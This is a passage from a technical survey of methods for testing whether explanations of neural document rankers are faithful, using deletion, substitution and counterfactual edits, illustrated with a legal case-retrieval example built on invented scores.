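The explanation methods a user can run depend first on the user's access to the ranking system. Anand and colleagues distinguish systems that reveal only the order of documents from those that also reveal scores, and note that most published work assumes that scores are available.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Internal weights | One run of the ranker | Where one layer draws its information |
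| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations per document | Why this score, or this gap between two documents |
| EXS, LIRME | Scores for edited documents | 2,000 edited copies per document in EXS | Why this score; in EXS, also what keeps A above an unchanged B |
| RankLIME | Order of edited lists | 240 to 540 seconds per explanation with BERT in the published tests | Which words reproduce the list |
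| RankingSHAP | Order of edited lists | Samples × documents | Which shared features determine the order |
| RankSHAP | Order of edited lists, plus scores or relevance labels | 5,000 samples × documents | Which words hold the top of the list in place |
| Multiplex | One ranked list and its texts | No further runs of the ranker | Which simple signals could imitate the list |

The Shapley methods require a lot of computation for court judgments. If each judgment fills 20 passages, taking 5,000 samples for each of ten judgments requires a million runs of the ranker for a single query. That may be acceptable for an audit, but it is too slow for a lawyer waiting for search results.

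Someone who has the model and wants to know whether boilerplate raised case A's score can use integrated gradients, which need the least computation of the reasonable choices. Someone who has only scores can use EXS or LIRME with sentences as parts. To explain case A's lead over case B, a method has to work on the difference between their scores or edit both documents. The listwise methods are better suited to a vendor or auditor who wants to know what drives results across many theft queries. Multiplex can run when a vendor reveals only the order of results, but its terms are then best treated as guesses to test on edited documents.

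## Testing a rationale by deleting text

Any of these methods will highlight three sentences in case A, whether or not the ranker used them. The most direct check is to delete those sentences and score the judgment again. If the ranker relied on them, the score should fall, and the three sentences alone should get most of the original score. Like LIME, this check needs only the ranker's scores for edited documents.

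### The procedure

For one query and one document, the steps are:

1. Score the full document.
2. Remove the rationale and score what is left.
3. Keep only the rationale and score that.
4. Remove randomly chosen text of the same length instead, and score what is left. Repeat this with other random choices and average the results.
5. Compare the scores.

The test leaves the query intact. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* for datasets that pair a query with a document, because the query determines how the model should process the document.

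In the theft example, suppose the ranker scores documents from 0 to 1 and gives case A these invented scores:

| Version of case A | Score | Drop from the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Full judgment | 0.90 | – |
| Without the three highlighted sentences | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| The three highlighted sentences alone | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Without three random sentences | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Write s(x) for the score of document x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the document without it. Then

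$$\text{necessity}=s(x)-s(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency gap}=s(x)-s(r)$$

Necessity is 0.35 here and the sufficiency gap is 0.10. A good rationale has a large necessity and a small gap.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, proposed the two measures in the form that most later work uses. It calls necessity "comprehensiveness" and uses the probability of the class that the model predicted as s. The two measures come from earlier work by Mo Yu and colleagues, and the idea of a document with its rationale cut out comes from Zaidan and colleagues in 2007. *ERASER* reports sufficiency as the gap, so lower is better, but *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) rescales it so that higher is better. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which direction they use.

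Either measure can be negative. If the three sentences alone scored 0.95, the gap would be −0.05. In ranking, a negative gap doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, since most of a long judgment may be irrelevant to the query. It would be common with BM25, because the formula penalises length.

The random deletions give the 0.35 its meaning. Removing the highlights costs 0.30 more than removing arbitrary sentences, so the ranker does depend on them. If random deletion had cost 0.33, the highlights would be hardly better than a blind choice. Sufficiency needs controls of its own, namely the score of three random sentences alone and the score of an empty document. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, a framework for testing explanations of language models, build the empty input s(∅) into the measure:

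$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

If a ranker gives the full document a score of 0.90 and the highlights alone 0.80, how much the highlights retain depends on the score for an empty document. If that score is 0.10, the full text adds 0.80 and the highlights add 0.70, or 88% of it. If it is 0.70, the full text adds 0.20 and the highlights add only half of that.

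### Removing text in steps

Deleting all three sentences at once cannot show whether the attribution method put them in the right order. A deletion curve can. It plots the score after removing the top-ranked sentence, then the top two, and so on. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drops:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus r_k)\big]$$

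Here r_k is all the text removed by step k, and r₀ is empty. Suppose removing the window sentence lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.72, then removing the navigation device sentence lowers it to 0.60, and then removing the confession lowers it to 0.55. The drops from the original score are 0, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.35, which gives an AOPC of 0.21. Another method might list the same sentences in reverse order, with drops of 0, 0.03, 0.14 and 0.35. Necessity is still 0.35, but the AOPC falls to 0.13.

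DeYoung and colleagues adapted a deletion test that Samek and colleagues had used on images, removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. As a control, they ordered tokens at random and averaged ten runs. The ERASER dataset closest to document ranking is FEVER, which pairs a claim with a source text that supports or refutes it. On FEVER, the average drop was 0.212 for LIME, 0.059 for gradients, 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random order. Comparison with the random control shows that attention was barely distinguishable from chance.

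Results were worse on long documents. On articles about clinical trials, which averaged 4,761 tokens, the drop was 0.046 for gradients, 0.006 for LIME and −0.001 for random order. A single word matters less in a longer text, but the model was also different and much poorer at its task, so it is unclear which caused the worse results. Court judgments are about as long as these articles, so deleting whole sentences or passages from them is more likely to produce a measurable effect than deleting single words.

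### When the score falls but the rank does not

Whether deleting case A's highlights changes the ranking depends on case B's score. Without its highlights, case A scores 0.55, so it still leads if case B scores 0.50 but drops to second place if case B scores 0.60. A tester who looked only at rank would call the same rationale unnecessary in the first situation and necessary in the second.

Near-ties cause the opposite error. If case B scored 0.88, deleting three random sentences would also move case A below it, because case A's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.85. Deleting the highlighted text would have the same effect on the rank, even though it lowers the score by 0.35 rather than 0.05. It is therefore best to report the score drop together with the document's lead over the next one.

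Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, extended both tests to a whole list. Their rankers took numeric features, such as BM25 scores and link counts, and the explanation was a small set F′ of the full feature set F. An explanation is valid if the ranker nearly reproduces its list from F′ alone, and complete if it cannot do so from the remaining features. With R(·) for the resulting order and τ for Kendall's tau,

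$$\text{validity}=\tau\big(R(F'),R(F)\big),\qquad \text{completeness}=-\tau\big(R(F\setminus F'),R(F)\big)$$

The lawyer could apply the same idea to text by editing every case on her list. Suppose the original order is A, B, C, D. Keeping only the highlights in each case changes the order to A, C, B, D. One of the six pairs has changed order, so validity is 0.67. Deleting the highlights instead gives B, A, D, C, where two pairs have changed order, so completeness is −0.33.

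Singh and colleagues trained three kinds of ranker on each of two public collections: linear regression, a model trained on document pairs, and LambdaMART. To choose the features, they started from an empty set and repeatedly added the feature that did most to put sampled document pairs in the ranker's order. One variant sets aside the pairs that are already clearly in order, so each new feature has to help with the others. The comparison was with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for single documents. These are the results for the MQ2008 collection, with five features chosen from 46:

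| Choice of features | Validity: regression | Validity: pairwise | Validity: LambdaMART | Completeness: regression | Completeness: pairwise | Completeness: LambdaMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.72 | −0.31 |
| SHAP, top document | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.52 | −0.07 |
| SHAP, top five documents | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
| Greedy | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
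| Greedy, setting pairs aside | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.36 | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.16 |

The variant in the last row has the highest validity for every ranker and, apart from random choice, the lowest completeness. This is probably because it avoids choosing features that duplicate one another, so the duplicates remain among the unchosen features and the ranker can rebuild much of its list from them. For one query in the other collection, MSLR, this variant chose only one of two closely related body-text scores and had a completeness of −0.6, while plain greedy search chose both and had −0.1.

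Singh and colleagues state that all their variants beat SHAP on validity, but for the pairwise model, plain greedy search reached 0.29 and SHAP 0.38. Where the greedy methods do beat SHAP, it is partly because they search for valid sets and SHAP does not. On MQ2008, an exhaustive search over sets of three features reached average validities between 0.76 and 0.86, well above any of the five-feature sets in the table. The low scores are therefore due more to the search method than to a need for many features. On MSLR, which has 136 features, the best method reached only 0.11, and the exhaustive search about 0.3.

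Heuss and colleagues object that such tests evaluate only which features an explanation selects. Two explanations that select the same five features get the same validity score, even if one assigns nearly all the importance to BM25 and the other to link counts.

### Longer rationales score better

A rationale that covers the whole judgment has a sufficiency gap of zero, and deleting it leaves the ranker no text to use. Both measures therefore favour long rationales. Suppose the system highlighted 15 of case A's 30 sentences, and these scored 0.88 alone. Their gap of 0.02 looks better than the gap of 0.10 for three sentences. But 15 random sentences might score 0.84 alone, and three random sentences only 0.30. The long rationale would then score 0.04 higher than random sentences of the same number, and the short one 0.50 higher.

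The same effect makes deletion curves harder to interpret. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tests explanations from a language model that flags unsafe prompts by deleting the first one, two, three or all of the text spans they name. In every comparison, necessity was higher when all the spans were deleted than when only one was. That would happen whenever the extra spans carried some evidence, so the increase alone does not show that the model chose its spans well.

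To control for length, a test can fix the rationale's length in advance and compare the rationale with many random selections of the same length. Basu and Chakraborty did this for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. They kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and measured how often the rationale retained more of the prediction than 50 random selections did, which they call the win rate. They tested two attribution methods, giving 56 combinations of model, task and method. In 18 of these, the win rate was below 50%, which is worse than chance, though two of the 18 were above 49% and so are not clear failures. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often ranked the first function words of a sentence highest. In a check on three models and one dataset, the win rate had no detectable correlation with how well the rationale matched words that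 people had marked.

Even with a control of equal length, the choice of length can change which method looks better. When Basu and Chakraborty raised the share of tokens kept from 10% to 50%, the win rate for GPT-2's attention on German text rose from 47% to 67%, while the rate for its gradients fell from 55% to 42%. A tester who chooses the length after seeing the results can therefore favour either method, so it is safer to report several lengths.

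The control also multiplies the computation by 50. If a judgment fills 20 passages, 50 random versions take up to 1,000 runs of the ranker, and a list of ten judgments takes 10,000. Even 50 selections give only a rough answer for a single document. The formula for the p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance, is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random selections that do at least as well}}{M+1}$$

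where M is the number of selections. In an example that Basu and Chakraborty describe as strongly faithful, the rationale beats 46 of 50 selections. This gives p = 5/51, or about 0.10, which would not pass the common threshold of 0.05. The control is more informative over hundreds of theft queries than for one pair of cases.

### Repeated evidence looks unnecessary

A deletion test can miss evidence that appears twice in a document. If the system highlights only one of two passages about the broken window, deleting that passage may barely change the score, as with deleting "dashcam" in the Shapley example.

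The usual sign of repeated evidence is a small sufficiency gap and a small necessity, which means the rationale is enough for the ranker, but so is the rest of the document. The tester should then delete all the passages about the window at once. If the score falls sharply, the ranker relied on the window, and the first test removed only one copy of the evidence. Finding every copy takes work, because a court may write "quarter light" in one place and "side glass" in another. The number of possible groups of passages to delete also grows quickly with the length of the judgment.

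When necessity and the sufficiency gap are both large, this suggests that the evidence works only in combination with other text. For example, a navigation device might count only when it appears alongside a vehicle. The rationale is then correct but omits context that the ranker also needed.

### Cut text is unfamiliar to the ranker

A judgment still reads like a judgment after three sentences are deleted, but three sentences alone, or a page with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the ranker's training data. A low score for such an out-of-distribution input may reflect its odd form rather than the missing evidence.

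Hase and colleagues found this objection imprecise. For one trained model, they argue, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop. The problem is that readers expect the drop to show what the model learned from data. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random numbers used to start training. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a tester replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for missing words. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never occurred in the classification data.

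Three checks can reveal the problem in a ranker. The first is to delete random text, which may lower the document's score nearly as much as deleting the rationale. The second is to test the same deletion on two copies of the ranker that differ only in their random initialization, since they may rank equally well but respond differently. The third is to remove the rationale in another way, which may change the result, as it sometimes did when Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with substitution.

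Basu and Chakraborty also show how much omitting a random control can distort the conclusion. They tested step-by-step reasoning from ten large language models with two procedures. One followed ERASER and accepted an explanation when the raw score exceeded 0.5. The other required the explanation to beat random selections at least 55% of the time. The procedures disagreed in 53 of 120 tests, and in 49 of those only the raw-score procedure accepted the explanation. In one sentiment test, deleting the chosen steps gave a necessity score of 0.86, but those steps beat random ones only 20% of the time because deleting almost anything damaged the output.

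### Putting something neutral in the gap

A tester can fill the gap left by a deletion with something that carries no information, instead of closing it. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens: cutting them out, replacing them with the mask token, setting their vectors to zero, blocking attention to them, and averaging the model's output over likely replacements. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of tokens at random from two classification datasets and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

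Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. With RoBERTa, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and with BERT, zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over likely replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method and took the most computation. Zero vectors are a common baseline for integrated gradients, so these results are a reason to use mask tokens there too.

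The advice suits BERT-style cross-encoders, because BERT was pretrained with mask tokens, but not every model. Basu and Chakraborty found that masking produced degenerate outputs in GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right. Attention's win rate on short film reviews was 60% with deletion and 13% with masking. A mask may therefore not be neutral when testing a ranker built on a left-to-right model.

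Filling the gap has another advantage for long judgments. If the ranker processes only the first 512 tokens, deleting a 60-token sentence from them brings in 60 tokens that were previously cut off. Any change in the score then reflects both the deleted text and the new text, and the score could rise. Filler of equal length avoids this by keeping the rest of the input in place.

### Retraining the ranker

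*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) removes the mismatch between cut inputs and the training data by retraining. In its procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), the tester uses an attribution method to identify the most important parts of every training and test example, removes them, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on cut inputs, a drop in accuracy indicates that the removed parts carried information that the remaining parts do not supply.

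Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each attribution method and each level of removal, so comparing four methods at five levels requires training 100 models. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives this amount of training as the reason for running ROAR only on CIFAR10, a collection of small images. For three of the methods tested there, including integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

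ROAR also doesn't answer the lawyer's question, because it evaluates new models. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's result indicates how well an attribution method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas AOPC measures the particular model. If the deployed ranker relies on "window" and that word is deleted from all the training cases, a new ranker can learn to use "glass" instead. Accuracy then stays level, even though the highlight on "window" was faithful to the deployed ranker. Retraining thus makes the problem of repeated evidence worse, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

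Blurrier explanations may also get better ROAR scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias". Consistent with this, smoothing one method's attribution maps in the CIFAR10 experiment was enough to bring its score level with those of the best methods. Both findings concern images, and it is unknown whether highlights spread over neighbouring words would gain a similar advantage.

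### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues proposed training the model to handle missing text before anyone tests it. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. The tester can then examine individual predictions from that same model without retraining it.

Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. When the tests removed random tokens, masked training improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods nearly disappeared. Masked training doubles the number of examples in every batch, and the system's owner has to do it before deployment.

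The explanations' scores also changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the necessity of LIME's rationales fell from 52 to 36 percentage points. On FEVER it fell from 34 to 22. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the measures easier to satisfy, because a deletion that pushes confidence to 0 or 1 is easier to find when the model has not been trained on such inputs. Another possible reason is that the two models work differently. A model trained on fragments has learned to answer from whatever text remains, so any single deletion may affect its output less.

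Training on copies with randomly deleted text could be a drawback in legal retrieval. A copy of case A may lose every sentence about the theft and still be labelled "relevant". This could teach the ranker to rely on courts or standard phrases that tend to appear in relevant cases. Hase and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy, but they tested classification, so the problem could still arise in ranking. Anyone who uses this method for ranking should check whether the results have shifted towards boilerplate.

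Their experiments also show that selecting rationales by these measures makes the measures less useful as a test. They sampled random sets of tokens, typically limited to 1,000 computations, and kept the set with the best score. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If a vendor chooses highlights by trying deletions until the scores are good, those scores are not independent evidence that the highlights are faithful.

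Li and colleagues trained for robustness more generally, so that small changes to the input vectors barely affect the output, and added a step that brings the model's attention closer to its attributions. Sufficiency and necessity improved on all six of their classification datasets, but training took 2.1 times as long. Like masked training, this method produces a new model, so it can help a vendor build a ranker that is easier to test but doesn't show whether the highlights from the lawyer's present system are faithful.

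### Court judgments and language-model rerankers

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, ran deletion tests on court judgments, but for classification rather than ranking. They used LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. Given the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights, it predicts which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant accuses the state of violating. They compared standard training with a variant meant to weaken stereotypes about social groups, running each from five random starting points.

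For 200 test cases, they kept the tokens that SHAP rated highest, replaced all others with mask tokens, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Lower values are better:

| Tokens kept | Standard training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Classification quality and necessity stayed about the same. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the modified training made the explanations less faithful. They found results in the same direction with integrated gradients and in a control that shuffled the word pairs used in the modified training.

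In the table, keeping the top 10% of tokens instead of the top 1% (about 51 instead of five in a 512-token input) made no difference with standard training, and with modified training it moved the prediction further from the one for the full text. More of the best evidence should have brought the prediction closer. The models seem to have been responding more to the mask tokens than to the added evidence, and El Kacemi and colleagues warn that masked inputs may make the probabilities unreliable. The attributions were also rough, because SHAP estimated values for up to 512 tokens from only 128 edited copies. The safest conclusion is that a change in training can alter deletion scores without changing accuracy, so a law firm should repeat its tests whenever the vendor updates the ranker.

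Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on language models also used classification and reasoning tasks, so the failure rates they reported may not hold for language models that rerank documents. Some of these rerankers read several documents in one prompt. Deleting a sentence from document A then changes the input for document B as well, and B's score may change even though its text has not. A deletion test on such a reranker has to record every document's score before and after the deletion, and the random control has to delete text from document A at a similar place in the prompt.

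## Testing a rationale by substituting and editing text

Deleting the sentence about the navigation device can show that the sentence raises case A's score, but not which part of the lawyer's query it matches. Her query describes a broken window, a parked car, the time of night and a stolen dashcam. She may assume that the ranker matched the navigation device with the dashcam when it matched "dashboard" with "car". To find out, a tester has to change the query and the judgment together. Deletion is poorly suited to this, and replacing text often works better. Replacement also lets the tester change a fact instead of removing it, for example to see whether case A would still rank first if the thief had taken an umbrella.

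### Matching a sentence to part of the query

*Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance* (Kim, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) defines an alignment as a link between part of a query and part of a document. In its example, the query is "Where is SIGIR 2022", about a research conference, and the document reads "SIGIR 2022 will be held in Madrid". An explanation might align "Where is" with "will be held in Madrid". A deletion test would remove "SIGIR 2022" from the query and check whether the aligned words in the document are enough to match what remains. But "Where is" alone is a different query, for which a BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO treats texts about how people use the expression as relevant. The ranker rated the Madrid sentence relevant to the full query but not to "Where is", so the deletion test provides no evidence about the alignment.

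Kim and colleagues therefore replace the rest of the query. They change "Where is SIGIR 2022" to "Where is CIKM 2022", which names another conference, and add "CIKM 2022" to the document so that the new words have a match there. The answer must still be a place, and the tester can now see whether "will be held in Madrid" supplies it.

Let t be the part of the query under test, w the substitute, d the document, r the aligned text and s the ranker's score for a query and a text. The sufficiency gap is then

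$$s(t\cup w,\;d\cup w)-s(t\cup w,\;r\cup w)$$

A small gap means the aligned text serves this part of the query about as well as the whole document does. To test necessity, they remove between a tenth and all of the aligned text, keep w in place, and check whether the score falls. Removing the text in portions penalises padding, because the score will not fall when a portion contains only irrelevant words.

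The substitutes are sequences of one to four words from the document collection. A substitute qualifies only if the ranker does not classify it as relevant to the new query on its own. Otherwise, the added words could produce a high score regardless of the aligned text.

For the theft query, a tester could keep "took a dashcam", replace the broken window and parked car with "after a wedding", and add "after a wedding" to case A. If the sentence about the navigation device is still enough for a high score, it probably answers the dashcam part of the query. However, Kim and colleagues tested short web queries, and a page of facts would need longer substitutes that still fit together.

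### What substitution improved

The main experiment had 3,176 cases, each consisting of a query, a sentence and one query word to align. The cases came from 50 MS MARCO queries and sentences that the ranker judged relevant. For each case, Kim and colleagues compared two alignments. One consisted of the words in the sentence that exactly matched the query word, and the other of the same number of tokens chosen at random. They ran each test in a yes/no version, with a score of 0.5 as the threshold for relevance, and in a continuous version that used the scores themselves.

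| Test | Prefers exact match | Prefers random | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, yes/no, deletion | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Necessity, yes/no, substitution | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| Sufficiency, yes/no, deletion | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Sufficiency, yes/no, substitution | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Necessity, continuous, deletion | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Necessity, continuous, substitution | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Sufficiency, continuous, either method | 97% | 3% | 0% |
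| Attention mask | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Substitution improved the yes/no necessity test the most. With deletion, 98% of the exact matches passed, but so did 87% of the random alignments. Kim and colleagues think this is because the shortened query made the sentence irrelevant whatever they removed from it. With substitution, 92% of exact matches and 33% of random alignments passed.

The continuous versions barely differed between deletion and substitution, which limits the case for substitution. Deletion would apparently give the same preferences when comparing two explanation methods over thousands of cases. But many of those preferences came from cases where shortening the query had pushed the score close to zero, so the test was comparing two near-zero scores. Substitution is safer for judging a single highlight. It also helped more when the tested phrase was made of common words, like "Where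 is". On such phrases, exact matches passed the sufficiency test 21% of the time with deletion and 75% with substitution.

The attention-mask test, from earlier work on a different task, blocks attention between the query and the document except between aligned tokens. It did no better than chance at distinguishing exact alignments from random ones. The random alignments that it scored above exact ones contained more full stops and question marks than usual. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ranker may use these tokens to combine information, so blocking them disrupts the score even if they play no part in matching.

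All of these results assume that exact match is the better alignment. That is reasonable for a BERT ranker on average, given the evidence that such rankers depend heavily on repeated query words, but the true alignment was unknown in all 3,176 cases. A test could do well here and still miss the match between "dashcam" and "driving recorder", which is the kind of match the lawyer most needs help with. Checking for this would require a ranker with known rules, like the one Heuss and colleagues wrote for their simulated talent search.

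### Searching for a small edit that changes the rank

The tests so far check an existing explanation. A counterfactual method instead generates one by searching for a small edit to a document or query that would change the ranking in a stated way. For example, it might report that "without these two sentences, the document would drop out of the top ten." The system runs the ranker on the edited text before reporting this, so the statement is true of the ranker.

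Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues (2023), in *CREDENCE*, built an interactive tool that produces such explanations for document rankers. It works with any ranker and needs only ranks. To explain a document's place in the top k, it does the following:

1. Count the query words in each sentence.
2. List the possible deletions, starting with single sentences, then pairs, then threes. Within each size, put those with the most query words first.
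3. Rerank the document after each deletion.
4. Report the first deletion that moves the document below position k.

This order guarantees that no smaller set of sentences would have worked. In the demonstration, a fake news article ranks third for "covid outbreak". Only its first and last sentences contain both query words, and deleting those two sentences drops it to 11th.

Guaranteeing the smallest successful deletion takes a lot of computation for court judgments. If case A has 30 sentences and the smallest successful deletion contains three, CREDENCE must first try all 465 deletions of one or two sentences. With 20 passages per judgment, that takes about 9,300 runs of the ranker. It may then have to try up to 4,060 sets of three. This version also still deletes sentences, so the ranker may be responding to unfamiliar text.

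The tool can instead edit the query, adding words from the document until the document ranks high enough. The article moves to second place for "covid outbreak 5G" and to first for "covid outbreak 5G microchip". The tool first tries words that are frequent in the document but rare in the other results, so the added words tend to show what sets the document apart.

The instance-based version searches the collection for a real, unedited document that resembles the explained one but ranks outside the top k. For the fake news article, it found a near copy without the words "covid" and "outbreak". A lawyer might find this the most natural form, since lawyers routinely compare similar cases with different outcomes. But two real judgments differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate which difference affected the ranking.

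Users can also write their own edits. Replacing "covid-19" with "flu" and removing "outbreak" moved the article from third place to eleventh. Rorseth and colleagues demonstrate all four versions only on this example and don't measure how well they work in general.

*CFE2* (Xu, Lamba and colleagues, 2023) tests a related method on five search datasets. Given two documents from the same results, the method edits the query until the lower one outranks the higher. It masks the most important query word, and a language model proposes replacements based on the masked query and the lower document. If none reverses the order, the method masks one more word. In the theft example, changing "took a dashcam" to "took a satchel" might put case B above case A. This would show the lawyer that the ranker's ordering of the two cases depends on the stolen object.

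The edits reversed the order in at least 99.8% of pairs. When Xu and colleagues only blanked out words, without filling the gaps, they reversed between 69% and 89%. On MS MARCO, the blanked queries were also less fluent than the edited ones. Their perplexity (how unlikely a text is according to a language model) was 4.2 times that of the original queries, compared with 1.8 times for the edited ones. All the pairs came from the top five results, where scores are often close, which makes the near-perfect success rate less impressive. Xu and colleagues prefer editing queries because search users can change a query but not a document. Because their method doesn't edit documents, it cannot directly test a highlight in case A.

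### Words that would raise a missing case

Suppose the best precedent for the dashcam theft ranks low because it describes a "driving recorder" taken through a "quarter light". The lawyer cannot learn this from highlights, which explain only the documents she is looking at. In *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, Chandna and Sen (2024) look for words that would raise such a document's rank if added to it, and they name legal case retrieval as a possible use.

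The method first trains a simple classifier for the query, which predicts from word counts whether a document will be in the top results. The classifier's vocabulary contains about 150 to 180 words. Optimisation then adjusts the target document's word counts until the classifier predicts a top result, with penalties that favour few changes. This produces several solutions, and the method selects one that only adds words. Finally, it adds those words to the document and runs the real ranker.

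The test used 100 queries from each of three collections, with five documents per query from outside the top ten. Chandna and Sen report what they call fidelity, which here means the share of documents whose rank improved, not a surrogate's agreement with the ranker. They compared their method with adding query words missing from the document and with adding top words from the five highest-ranked documents. These are the results with logistic regression as the classifier:

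| Ranker | Words added | MS MARCO passages | MS MARCO documents | Robust04 news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Chandna and Sen | 69% | 57% | 58% |
| BM25 | Missing query words | 50% | 48% | 56% |
| BM25 | Top words | 42% | 40% | 41% |
| ColBERT | Chandna and Sen | 75% | 71% | 74% |
| ColBERT | Missing query words | 56% | 34% | 38% |
| ColBERT | Top words | 48% | 36% | 38% |
| MonoT5 | Chandna and Sen | 82% | 74% | 75% |
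| MonoT5 | Missing query words | 52% | 54% | 63% |
| MonoT5 | Top words | 75% | 68% | 75% |

The method did best with MonoT5, a cross-encoder. So did the simpler alternative of borrowing top words, which matched the method on Robust04. Chandna and Sen also adapted the idea behind CREDENCE by adding sentences that contain query words. With MonoT5, this raised 71%, 70% and 72% of documents in the ranking on the three collections.

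A document that moves only from position 60 to 59 counts as a success, but the edits are large. With MonoT5, the method added about 13 words to passages that averaged 65, a fifth of their length. Chandna and Sen say they want explanations that are sufficient and don't limit the number of words. The result is a list of unconnected words, so an edited document may be as unfamiliar to the ranker as one with words removed. Their comparisons also lack a control that adds random words.

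One baseline result is hard to reconcile with the BM25 formula. On MS MARCO passages, adding an average of 5.6 missing query words improved the BM25 rank only half the time. With the usual constants, the extra length would lower the score from a query word that already appears once by about 3%, while each new match adds nearly its full weight. The total score should therefore rise almost every time, unless the missing words are words like "the" that the index ignores. The published margins over that baseline need checking.

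Three researchers with doctorates in information retrieval rated the added words for 30 documents and found most of them intuitive, which supports the words' plausibility. The evidence that the ranker depends on these words is the change in rank after adding them, and anyone with access to the ranker can repeat that check for a single case. If adding "dashcam" to the driving-recorder judgment moves it from position 80 to position 4, the lawyer learns that the ranker failed to match a synonym and that she should search again with other words.

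### Turning a counterfactual into a test of a highlight

An unrestricted search for a counterfactual may edit any part of the document, so to test a highlight, the tester edits only the highlighted text and looks for a change that alters the ranking. The edit should be small and read naturally, so that the change in rank is not due to a wholesale rewrite or broken text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, automated such a test for text classification:

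1. Use an attribution method to find the most important 10% of tokens, and mask them.
2. Let a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with text that fits a different label.
3. Check whether the classifier's prediction changes.
4. If it doesn't, repeat with 20%, then 30%, up to 50% of the tokens.

The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest masked tokens. On short film reviews, with a fine-tuned Gemma language model as the classifier, a simple gradient measure needed an average of 33.5% of tokens masked, compared with 44.6% for random selection. KernelSHAP needed 44.1% and integrated gradients 45.7%, so neither clearly beat random selection. The result is weak evidence against integrated gradients, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh averaged over only five points, while the method's inventors recommended at least 20. On news topics, every method was within about three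 percentage points of random selection, so the test hardly separated them.

They also measured how often an edit produced unusual input, meaning text less probable under the classifier than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Gemma without task-specific training, masking tokens produced unusual input 93% to 99% of the time and erasing them 20% to 81%, compared with 1% to 11% for the editors. For the fine-tuned version, no method exceeded 2.3%. If the same holds for ranking, natural replacements matter more for general language models used as rerankers than for a cross-encoder trained on the task.

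In a ranking version of the test, suppose that case B scores 0.75 and that edits to case A give these invented scores:

| Edit to case A | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1 |
| Highlighted: "navigation device from the dashboard" becomes "umbrella from the back seat" | 0.70 | 2 |
| Highlighted, same meaning: "navigation device" becomes "satnav" | 0.88 | 1 |
| Not highlighted: an adjournment of "two weeks" becomes "three weeks" | 0.89 | 1 |

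The first edit shows that case A's lead depends on the highlighted text, and the adjournment edit controls for the effect of editing itself. The paraphrase helps show whether the ranker depends on the words "navigation device" or on the kind of object. If "satnav" had also lowered the score to 0.70, the ranker would seem to depend on the words. A deletion test cannot make this distinction because it removes the words and the fact together.

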